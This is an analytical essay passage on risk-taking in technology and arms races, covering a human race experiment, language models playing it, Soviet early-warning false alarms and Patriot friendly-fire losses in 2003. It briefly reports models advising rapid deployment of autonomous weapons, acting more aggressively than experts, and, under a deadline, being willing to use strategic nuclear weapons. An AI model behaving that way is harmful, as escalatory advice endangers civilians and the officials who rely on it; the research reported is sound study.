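The players were strangers recruited online, and each took the role of a company developing a new technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, worth 1 step of progress, and Unsafe development, worth 1.5 steps. The race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, which gives an average length of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Unsafe also paid 1.4 points more per round than Safe, whatever the other player did.

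Unsafe choices raised a player's risk of a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60% maximum faced a 30% risk. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, and it did not reduce the other player's earnings.

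The table gives the points a player could expect from an average race under two simple strategies. The last column shows how often participants chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Participants' Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
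| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

With a 10% maximum, always choosing Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. With a 60% or 90% maximum, a player who must choose either always Safe or always Unsafe does best by matching the rival, as in the coordination game described earlier. But real players can mix their moves, which makes an all-Safe race easy to disrupt. If the rival always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a 90% maximum, that one choice carries a 10% risk of a setback and raises the expected payoff from 59 points to about 99.

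### What the players responded to

The rate of Unsafe play was 56% at both of the higher risk levels, even though the stakes were very different. At 90% risk, two players who always chose Unsafe could each expect about 14 pence, compared with £1.18 if both always chose Safe. The researchers had measured willingness to gamble beforehand by asking everyone to pick one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to a coin flip between 2 and 70. The choice of gamble did not predict Unsafe play.

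The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that players were not behaving as their original model predicted. This group chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two in a simple comparison. But 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group. In regressions that controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to gamble, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

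Fernández Domingos and Han then analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 participants to see how each race unfolded. The clearest pattern was that people tended to copy their opponent's last move. In the simpler regressions, the coefficient on that move was 0.86, or 0.83 with the player's own first move included (p < 0.001 for both). A coefficient of 0.83 means that a player with a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent chose Safe would have about a 70% chance after the opponent chose Unsafe. In the fullest regression, which includes interactions between predictors, the coefficient was 0.61 (p = 0.002) for players whose own last move was Safe. People who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later, though this effect was only marginally significant in the fullest regression.

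Copying is a sensible response to a coordination game, and people often copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas too. But the evidence for copying here depends on the statistical method. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, which gives each pair of players its own baseline, the coefficient on the opponent's last move falls to 0.28 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). The strongest predictor is instead the player's own last move, at −0.62 (p < 0.001). People who had just chosen Unsafe were less likely to choose it again. The separate baselines probably absorb some of the copying, since two players who imitate each other end up with similar habits.

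### Does falling behind make people take risks?

The experiment does not give the title's claim much support. When the regression simply adds race position to the other predictors, players who were further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe, though not significantly so. The expected effect appears only in the fullest regressions, where it depends on what both players did in the previous round. Adding up the coefficients from the one version in which it reaches significance gives these estimates:

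| Previous round | Effect on Unsafe play of being one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 |

On the first estimate, an extra step of lead would lower a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 43%. This is weak evidence, because the analysis was unplanned and has so many coefficients. The p-value is 0.048, and it rises to 0.113, no longer significant, if the regression leaves out the player's first move. After a round in which both players chose Unsafe, probably the most common case, the estimate has the opposite sign.

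The rules of the game make it hard to tell how a player's position affects their choices. Unsafe moves are faster, so people who favor them tend to get ahead, and differences between leaders and laggards partly reflect who they were to begin with. Setbacks hit only winners and tied players, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points per round from Unsafe without danger. An Unsafe move by a trailing player might therefore be a desperate attempt to catch up or a cautious way to earn slightly more money. The experiment is a poor test of Stafford and colleagues' prediction that some laggards gamble, because in their model the gamble can ruin both sides.

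A better test would give one randomly chosen player a head start. It would also include people playing alone, because every participant here had a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han recommend policies that reduce competitive pressure, but they never varied that pressure, so their data can't show how much risk people would have taken without it.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play the same game (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026). Each model played 30 races against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people.

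The people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22%, Claude Opus 5 at 33% and GPT-5.4-nano at 54%. The other two Gemini models chose it at least 73% of the time.

GPT-5.4-nano comes closest to the human average, but its choices follow a different pattern. Pham and colleagues trained a program to predict each player's next choice from five facts about the race, then measured how much the program relied on each fact. The opponent's last move carried 48% of the weight for people but only 7% for GPT-5.4-nano, and no single fact predicted the model's choices well. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is roughly what a player facing its own copy should do given the payoffs. People hardly changed their choices as the maximum risk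 changed.

Each model's play also varied little. The researchers sorted the races into 11 recurring patterns. All 11 appeared among the people, while every Claude Opus 5 race fit one of two.

In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which seemed to support the idea that falling behind leads to risk. But when the prompt described the company's executive as risk-seeking, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues think this reversal probably occurs because a player that has often chosen Unsafe is more likely to be leading, a problem that also affects the human data.

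Changing the executive's description from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points in every model the researchers tested this way. But a person's measured willingness to gamble had almost no relation to how that person played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time and worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17%. When the researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, the smaller model's choices sometimes depended on which letter meant Safe. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game much better, but their choices alone don't show whether they do.

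### Advice on autonomous weapons

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models as advisers in 1,535 short scenarios, each built around a simple two-player game. In one scenario, a mid-sized state already has prototype drones that can find and kill targets without human confirmation. Its defense minister must decide whether to accept verifiable limits on lethal autonomous weapons or deploy them quickly, and its main rival faces the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast advised the minister to deploy quickly, while Claude Opus 4.5 advised accepting the limits.

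In all 490 scenarios with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, each model advised both sides separately, without knowing what the other side would do. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended cooperation to both sides in 98% of these scenarios, GPT-5.2 in 59%, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. The average for all 15 models was 47%.

Cobben and colleagues count mutual cooperation as the correct result because it gives the two sides the highest combined payoff. That is a reasonable measure of safety for the world, but not of whether the minister got good advice. The scenario is a prisoner's dilemma, so accelerating is better for the minister's own state whatever the rival does. When the researchers paired each model's advice with the other models' advice, Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual cooperation in these dilemmas fell by about 44 percentage points on average, because many of the other models advised the rival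 to defect.

The scenario also can't show whether a real race to field autonomous weapons is a prisoner's dilemma, because the researchers had another model, GPT-5.1, write each story to fit a game they had already chosen. The story strongly affected the results. When the researchers removed it and showed only the payoffs, mutual cooperation by Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 98% to zero.

The researchers then tried to improve the results in six of the models. Adding a trusted mediator helped most, raising the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points across all the games. But the mediator told the model which action to take, so the gain may mostly reflect a willingness to follow advice. Reassurance about the rival sometimes backfired. In games where each side gains by pressing ahead if the other gives way, but disaster follows if both press ahead, each side took the reassurance as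 an opportunity to press ahead. The disaster rate rose from 6% without any message to 26% when the models were told that the other side intended to give way, and to 38% when they were told that a contract bound it to do so.

### From small prizes to governments

The participants in the human experiment were members of the public who spent about 20 minutes on it for £2 plus a bonus of up to £5. A government has expert staff and far more to lose. Higher stakes could make it more careful or more afraid of falling behind, and the experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

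The experiment also leaves out shared harm, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players who gamble this often with their own earnings might gamble at least as often with other people's safety, but the experiment didn't test this. Players also had no option equivalent to keeping the present system and never fielding the new one, because Safe was a slower way of competing.

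Copying a rival's last move is probably the result most likely to carry over to real races, since it appeared even between anonymous strangers with no history of hostility. Those players could see each other's moves, but a government that has to guess may copy a move its rival never made, as the United States did when it built missiles to close a gap that didn't exist.

Language models are a doubtful substitute for officials. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models' behavior matters more directly if governments ask them for advice, and a deadline can change it. Payne ran only 21 games simulating nuclear crises. Without a time limit, GPT-5.2 was passive and lost every game against another model. With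 a deadline, it won 75% of such games and was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons to avoid defeat.

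## Soviet nuclear warning systems, 1979–1984

Around 1980, Soviet leaders grew more afraid that the United States might launch a surprise nuclear attack. A historical study by the CIA (1997) describes how Soviet intelligence services went on alert in 1981 to watch for one, and concludes that the fear was closer to genuine than to propaganda. The watch included two automated systems. A group of satellites called Oko looked for missile launches from American territory. At the KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, a computer model calculated whether the Soviet Union was becoming weak enough to tempt the United States to attack. Both systems were much simpler than modern AI, but officials also had to decide how far to trust them.

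### Why the Soviet Union fielded a faulty satellite system

The Soviet Union already had warning radars, but a ground radar normally can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a declassified review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, estimates that these radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of American intercontinental missiles. A satellite can detect the heat of a missile's engines almost immediately after launch. The board calculates that satellites and a new kind of long-range radar together extended the warning to about 30 minutes. Podvig's *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002) reports that the long-range radars never played a significant role, so the extra time depended mostly on the satellites.

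Only 7 of the first 13 Oko satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Each carried an explosive charge that went off if the satellite lost contact with the ground, and 11 of 31 satellites blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The software was also faulty. The armed forces still accepted Oko for limited service in 1978, although it never had more than two working satellites that year. Continuous coverage needed at least four, because each could watch the American missile fields for only about six hours a day.

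Until 1981 the Oko satellites flew in experimental positions from which they could not observe the American missile fields. Podvig thinks they were probably watching test launches from California. This long trial could show whether the satellites detected real launches, but much less about false alarms over the missile fields, which they were not yet watching. Oko formally entered full service in December 1982, after the number of working satellites reached seven.

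The histories give no failure rate for Oko, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, finds strong signs that the operators of the warning system understood its reliability was low. He also notes that documents about Soviet nuclear accidents are almost nonexistent, so the reasons for fielding Oko anyway must partly be inferred. One is probably that the satellites supplemented the radars rather than replacing them. Another may be the arms race, although the Pershing II missiles that NATO was preparing to station in West Germany were a poor reason to hurry. By Soviet calculations, these missiles would cut the warning of an attack on Moscow to about 8 minutes, but Oko watched only the missile fields in the United States and could not have detected their launch.

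The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in the life of a new warning system. Oko's best-known false alarm came nine months after the system entered full service.

### The false alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of Oko's command center south of Moscow when the computer reported a missile launch from the United States. Within minutes it reported four more and raised the alert to "missile attack." The alarm went automatically to the next command center up the chain of command, and apparently also to the General Staff, the headquarters of the Soviet armed forces.

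Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. They could also look at the satellite's pictures, which did not confirm a launch, and Petrov reported to his superiors that the alarm was false. The Arms Control Association describes him as refusing to pass the alert to Moscow, but according to Podvig, the alert had already gone up the chain of command and Petrov added his judgment that it was wrong.

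Petrov later gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in such a tense year, a judgment about the base rate. He expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, so the warning looked more like a fault than an attack. He also knew that the system was new and that false alarms happened.

An official commission reportedly found that the software had misread the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the likely cause. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was directly in line with Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and the sun. High clouds above the base probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. As different clouds caught the light, the computer counted more launches. The designers had chosen a viewing angle that skimmed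 the edge of the Earth to keep out reflected sunlight, but near the equinox that angle made the reflections far brighter.

If this is right, the same error produced all five launch reports. Anyone who treated them as independent evidence would have wrongly grown more certain with each one.

Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat to avoid admitting that the hardware had been, in the words of Forden and colleagues, "rushed into service." According to Podvig's *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022), Oko's designers took particular pride in having computers, rather than people, assess the signals, and Petrov had to contradict the computers' assessment.

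### What stood between an alarm and a launch

Petrov had no power to launch anything. The command centers of the early-warning army, the Air Defense Forces and the General Staff were above him, and each could assess the alarm for itself. If the General Staff had taken it seriously, an officer would have set up a conference call that probably included the Soviet leader, the defense minister and the chief of the General Staff.

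In peacetime, Soviet control systems were physically unable to carry out a launch order until the leaders sent a *preliminary command*, which opened the communication channels. After that, the General Staff would normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone gave the order to fire. Around 1970, the Soviet Union had considered launching on warning alone, but rejected it and planned to absorb an attack and strike back with the missiles that survived. In the early 1980s it began preparing to fire back while an attack was still under way, but that plan also required explosions first.

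Earlier false alarms had passed through this chain. In January 1978 the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran a training program without telling anyone while showing the system to a visiting party official. The General Staff received a warning of a Chinese missile attack, and the early-warning army withdrew the warning about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In March 1979 the system processed the track of an American missile used for calibration as a real attack. Neither error led anyone to begin the launch procedure.

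### The alarm rule when both errors are catastrophic

The alarm rule sets the threshold for acting at C_F / (C_F + C_M), where C_F is the harm from acting on a false alarm and C_M is the harm from missing a real attack. Launching missiles on a false alarm would start an unintended nuclear war, which would harm Soviet citizens, Americans and people in countries with no part in the dispute. Because C_F is so large, a small probability of attack does not justify launching, even though missing a real attack would also be very harmful.

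The harm from a miss is also easy to overstate, because launching early does not stop missiles already in the air. For a country that can retaliate after an attack, C_M is only the extra loss from retaliating late, mainly the weapons destroyed on the ground. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold for launching would be 50%. If a false launch did 100 units of harm and a late response did 20, it would be 83%.

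The size of the extra loss depends on how many weapons would have survived. The advisory board believed that, after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their planners wanted. That shortfall may have alarmed Moscow, but it still left about 1,500 warheads. According to a Soviet document cited by Podvig, only about 15% of mobile missile launchers were expected to survive, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

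The preliminary command had a much lower threshold than a launch order, because leaders could still decide not to fire after sending it. If failing to prepare for a real attack were 200 times as bad as preparing for a false one, a probability of attack above 0.5% would justify sending the command. An unreliable warning system can therefore be useful if its alarms lead only to steps that officials can reverse. The preliminary command still carried some risk, because it also authorized a reserve command post to order a launch if that post detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership.

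### What a second sensor adds

Suppose that the chance of an American attack on any given night is 1 in 100,000. A satellite system detects 95% of attacks and gives a serious false alarm on one night in 1,000. Radars perform equally well, and their errors are independent of the satellites' errors. These invented numbers illustrate how much a second source can change the result.

| Evidence | Probability that an attack is under way |
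|---|---|
| Satellite alarm, before the radars could detect anything | 0.9% |
| Satellite alarm, with no radar alarm when one is due | 0.05% |
| Satellite alarm and radar alarm | 90% |
| The same two alarms, if one in 10 satellite false alarms has a cause that also sets off the radars | 8% |

On these figures, a satellite alarm alone would justify the preliminary command but fall far short of the 83% needed for a launch. Two independent alarms would pass that threshold. But requiring both would miss almost 10% of attacks, compared with 5% for the satellites alone. The Soviet Union could tolerate such misses because explosions on its territory would reveal the attack anyway.

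The second sensor has to be independent because, as the last row shows, even a modest overlap in the causes of error removes most of the benefit. The original Soviet plan combined satellites with radars partly because the two work on different physical principles. Sunlight on clouds can trigger a false alarm in an infrared sensor, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. When a training program feeds false data into the computers, the error is harder to catch because it enters after the sensing stage.

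In 1984 the Soviet Union added a satellite that stayed above the Atlantic and could observe the American missile fields from a different direction. Forden and colleagues argue that at least one of the two viewing angles would always be free of reflections. The new satellite was the same type as the others, so it gave less protection against faults in their shared design.

Waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning was safer, but it also gave up most of the speed that made Oko attractive. If satellites give 30 minutes' warning and radars 13, leaders who require both must wait about 17 minutes and then have no more time to decide than they would with radars alone. This helps explain Podvig's view that satellites could confirm an attack but could not give Soviet leaders more time to decide.

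The same problem arises whenever a warning system has too few satellites. In a RAND paper's hypothetical scenario, only one Russian satellite can observe the northern United States one night, and it can't distinguish missile launches from gas fires or sunlight on clouds. A December 2025 post on Podvig's blog reported that Russia's warning satellites were not in good shape.

### The KGB's computer model

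While Oko was meant to detect missiles in flight, the KGB tried to predict an attack before it began, through a program called RYAN, or VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack." According to the advisory board, the KGB developed a computer model in the mid-1970s and began using it in 1979. The model drew on 40,000 weighted pieces of military, political and economic data, reportedly chosen from the factors Soviet analysts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees kept the model up to date.

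The model gave the United States a fixed score of 100 and rated the Soviet Union against it. KGB specialists thought the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior at 40, safe from an American first strike at 60, and comfortably so at 70. By 1984 its rating had fallen to 45.

The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, received monthly reports based on the model. If the rating fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. According to a partly censored passage in the review, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. But the advisory board found no evidence that the Politburo had made plans based on the model or that the military had tied the model to its operations. The board concluded that the model's influence on the Politburo was "not clear."

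The board suspected that Soviet leaders trusted the model because most had trained as engineers and it appeared to put a confusing situation into numbers. An article attached to a US memo mentions a computerized Soviet method of this kind with supposedly "highly objective" results, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents. But the model measured strength, and the KGB had simply assumed that a much stronger United States might attack. A decline in the Soviet economy could push the rating toward 40 without any change in American intentions.

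Nobody could test that assumption either, because no country had ever launched a surprise nuclear missile attack. Engineers could compare Oko's reports with real missile tests, but the KGB had no cases from which to estimate how often its computer would miss an attack or raise a false alarm. The limits of 60 and 40 were therefore judgments, although the computer made them look like measurements.

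### How looking for an attack could confirm the fear

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the new US administration was preparing for war. He ordered KGB stations abroad to look for signs of an attack. A new unit had to prepare the first instructions by November, although its staff asked for more time. Some officers in the field thought the rush produced poorly designed requirements, and many of the KGB's senior specialists on the United States and military affairs apparently had serious doubts about some of Andropov's views.

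The list of things to watch included American leaders' emergency aircraft, the civil defense agency, movements of money and gold on Wall Street, and movements of fine jewelry and rare paintings. Many such signs occur in peacetime, so finding one is weak evidence of war.

More effort also produces more reports. Suppose 12 of 40 signs on a list are present in an ordinary month and 24 would be present before an attack. Officers who notice half of them will send 6 reports in peacetime and 12 before a war. If an urgent order leads them to notice every sign, they will send 12 reports in peacetime. An analyst in Moscow who compares this with the previous year's total will see reports double, the same increase that preparations for war would have caused.

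The orders also spread the fear. A former KGB officer recalled one that told departments to collect more information because there was already some indicating that NATO was preparing for a third world war. This gave officers a reason to interpret ambiguous events as threatening, and their reports could then seem to support the original claim. In 1988, US intelligence analysts thought the computer model's results might have added to the KGB's sense of urgency in a similar way.

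American actions gave further false signs of attack. The advisory board quotes the FBI as warning that some double agents had passed on material that could suggest the United States was able and willing to strike first. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise in releasing nuclear weapons, during which some American aircraft reportedly taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviet Union put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. Leonard Perroots, the US Air Force's intelligence chief in Europe, advised against raising the American alert level in response. Raising it would have given the Soviet Union another sign of attack, caused by its own alert. The board called his advice fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him how frightened the Soviet leaders might be.

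In 1984, US intelligence estimates confidently dismissed Soviet talk of war as propaganda. The board criticized them for offering a single conclusion without considering what would happen if it was wrong. It recommended estimating both how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to wrongly reject it, which is the reasoning behind the alarm rule.

### How close the danger was

The review concludes that the Soviet fear was real, but US intelligence was long divided on the question. A 1987 estimate still held that top Soviet leaders generally did not consider a surprise attack in peacetime a serious prospect. Much of the later evidence came from Oleg Gordievsky, a senior KGB officer who defected to Britain.

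Researchers also disagree about how dangerous the satellite alarm was. Forden, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, writes that Russian and American missile crews have each twice come close to launching because of false warnings. *False alarm, nuclear danger*, which he wrote with Podvig and Postol, called the 1983 incident "all but disastrous." By 2025 Podvig considered the danger "somewhat exaggerated," because he found no evidence that the higher command centers were ready to believe the alarm. *The Hazards of Operations Involving Nuclear Weapons during the Cold War* likewise concludes that none of the false alarms it examines posed a large danger of accidental war.

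The safeguards make Podvig's later view more convincing, provided that leaders would have followed the procedure in a crisis. Some evidence suggests that military plans called for acting sooner. *Dangerously Straining the System* (Maloney, 2015) cites a 2005 interview in which Matvei Burlakov, a former commander of Soviet forces in Germany, said the plan was to strike first when tensions began to rise. The advisory board also reports that Soviet exercises regularly had Soviet forces strike just before an expected NATO nuclear attack in Europe.

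These accounts may describe different forces. Podvig's evidence concerns the long-range missiles that the Soviet Union would have used to retaliate against an attack from the United States, while Burlakov commanded troops facing NATO. The rule of waiting for explosions may have protected against a false alarm from Oko, but not against a war starting in Germany because each side had misread the other's preparations.

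## Patriot missile batteries in Iraq, 2003

A Patriot battery defends troops against aircraft and shorter-range missiles. Its crew must intercept a missile before it lands, unlike Soviet leaders, who could wait for proof of a nuclear attack because they expected to be able to retaliate afterward. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, none of which did any damage. They also shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, believing it was Iraqi.

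### How a battery identified and engaged targets

A Patriot radar tracks objects in the air, and a computer classifies each one as, for example, an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The computer uses the object's flight path and other characteristics, including its response to *identification friend or foe* equipment, which sends a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. Two soldiers in a truck-mounted control station watch the results on their screens.

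In semi-automatic mode, a Patriot battery fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had studied Patriot since the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier American system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He argues that Safeguard's logic suited Patriot badly because Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the airspace is more crowded and mistakes are more likely. The automatic mode also gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement.

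When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles. According to Hawley, a ballistic missile engagement is too fast and complex for a person to direct each step. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the 2003 war and found that Patriot's operation was by then largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

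### What the Army knew before the war

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that a series of operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and the Army did not teach crews about it. No test had checked whether operators could catch the errors, though everyone assumed they would. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, adds that testers had identified the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an *anti-radiation missile*, which homes in on a radar's signal.

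In 1992, after reports of close calls in the Gulf War, Hawley wrote a paper warning the Army about the dangers of relying on the automatic mode. The Army later reduced its crews' training and experience. The identification equipment was another known weakness. Its encrypted version had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board said it was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed the problem.

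More warnings came just before the invasion. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) cites an internal Army report that a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks, but that units in Kuwait had not heard about them. Robert Riggs, a television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, saw the same fault there. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations center shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An officer reported the false tracks to higher command daily. Raytheon's training system could not reproduce the tracks for practice.

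None of these warnings included a failure rate. Hawley says specialists in his field are good at predicting which kinds of error will occur, but poor at predicting when or how many. The Army had good reason to expect Patriot to mistake some aircraft for missiles, but nobody seems to have estimated how often that would happen in airspace as crowded as Iraq's.

### The three incidents

Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado bomber was returning to its base in Kuwait. As the plane began to descend, a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an identification signal, received no reply and fired, killing both people aboard the Tornado.

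The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes a chain of causes. The Patriot computer's criteria were much too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. Nobody had loaded the second, unencrypted code that the battery could also have used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a neighboring battery and had little information about the wider air picture.

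The Ministry says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than 10 seconds. If the soldiers had waited a little longer before firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had followed the rules for self-defense, and the American inquiry found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

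The next day, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt no one, according to US Central Command (Fox News, *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*). The Defense Science Board says the target was believed to be an enemy missile site. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly near them, according to *Machine Failing*. A false alarm could therefore endanger the battery even if its crew never fired.

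Navy Lieutenant Nathan White shared that fear and, in his last email home, listed avoiding Patriots among his main concerns (UPI, 2003). On 2 April, a Patriot missile destroyed his F/A-18 and killed him as he returned from a mission near Karbala.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a battery fired, but they left the computers in automatic mode. When a ballistic missile appeared to be heading for one of the batteries, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered crews to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director wanted only to prepare, but once the launchers were ready, the system fired automatically. According to Central Command's summary, as described in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command center instead ordered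 the launch of two missiles. The battalion's data recorders were not working, so investigators could not fully reconstruct the events.

The missile on the screens was a false track. When Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their signals could interfere and create such a track. Two batteries and the headquarters all reported a missile, and each report made the other crews more confident. Their agreement was weak evidence because the errors shared a cause, as with the five launches reported by the Soviet satellite system. Hawley believes the interceptor flew toward the false target, switched on its seeker and found White's aircraft instead.

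White's companion in a second F/A-18 survived. That aircraft also appeared as a ballistic missile to a Patriot battery about 100 miles to the south, and the crew there received orders to launch. Because it was farther away, officers had time to check its flight data, and they held fire. Riggs's sources say the crew of the battery involved in White's death saw 15 missiles on their screens the next day. They had lost contact with headquarters and had authority to shoot, but the officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing.

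### Why rare errors were enough

Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the 30 days of fighting that the Board examined. Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy missiles in that time, so there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for each missile engaged. The two shootdowns were about one for every 20,500 flights. A system that made the right decision on 99.99% of flights would have shot down about four aircraft.

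Measuring errors by flight also understates how reliable Patriot had to be. About 60 batteries were operating, and several could track the same aircraft, so the Board thought they might have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft. If they made two million, one error per million observations would explain both losses. The Board therefore recommended safe return corridors for aircraft as well as better identification equipment. Corridors reduce the number of chances for error by keeping aircraft out of a battery's field of fire, which may be easier than lowering the error rate.

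Precision, the share of firings that were correct, looks much better. Nine of the 11 US engagements were against real missiles, or 82%. At that precision, firing is the right choice unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than 4.5 times as bad as letting a missile through. But this average combines two kinds of alarm. Of the ten supposed ballistic missiles that batteries fired on, nine were real. The only supposed anti-radiation missile they fired on was the Tornado. One case can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that the two kinds of alarm needed different rules.

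The alarms on the screens were also far less reliable than the decisions to fire. Riggs reports hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, but Iraq fired few real missiles. In April 2003, Central Command counted nine that Patriots destroyed and six more that crews left alone because of where they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. If there were 200 false tracks, no more than about one missile alarm in ten was real. Most of the false alarms led to no launch, so crews, commanders or the system's own later updates must have filtered out many errors.

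### The choice to deploy and the choice of mode

Deploying Patriot was probably right, even counting the three deaths from the shootdowns. The Board judged eight of the nine interceptions successful and the ninth probably successful. The three deaths would outweigh that benefit only if the nine missiles together would have killed fewer than three people. In 1991, a single Scud that a Patriot battery failed to intercept killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks in Saudi Arabia. The missiles Iraq fired in 2003 might have done less damage, but all nine were heading for areas that Patriot had orders to defend. Commanders also feared chemical warheads.

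The Army could have reduced the danger without postponing the deployment. It could have told crews in Kuwait what the battery in Jordan had seen and narrowed the criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile. Planners could have routed returning aircraft around the batteries.

The choice of automatic mode is harder to judge. One argument for it is that a large attack would overwhelm human operators. The Board thought this argument did not fit the war well, since batteries engaged an average of one missile every three or four days. But according to Riggs, intelligence briefings had predicted a preemptive missile attack with weapons of mass destruction, and heavy chemical attacks around Karbala. Given those predictions, it was reasonable to start the war ready for a mass attack. Leaving the mode unchanged after the Tornado incident was much less reasonable, because by then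 few missiles had come and a known fault had killed two people.

Speed is a separate argument for automatic mode, even against a single missile. If a ballistic missile engagement is too fast for semi-automatic mode, as Hawley believes, switching to that mode would have let some missiles through. The batteries had no setting in which the computer made all the calculations and then waited for a person's consent. Commanders tried to improvise one with the standby rule, but it failed because an order to get ready had become an order to fire.

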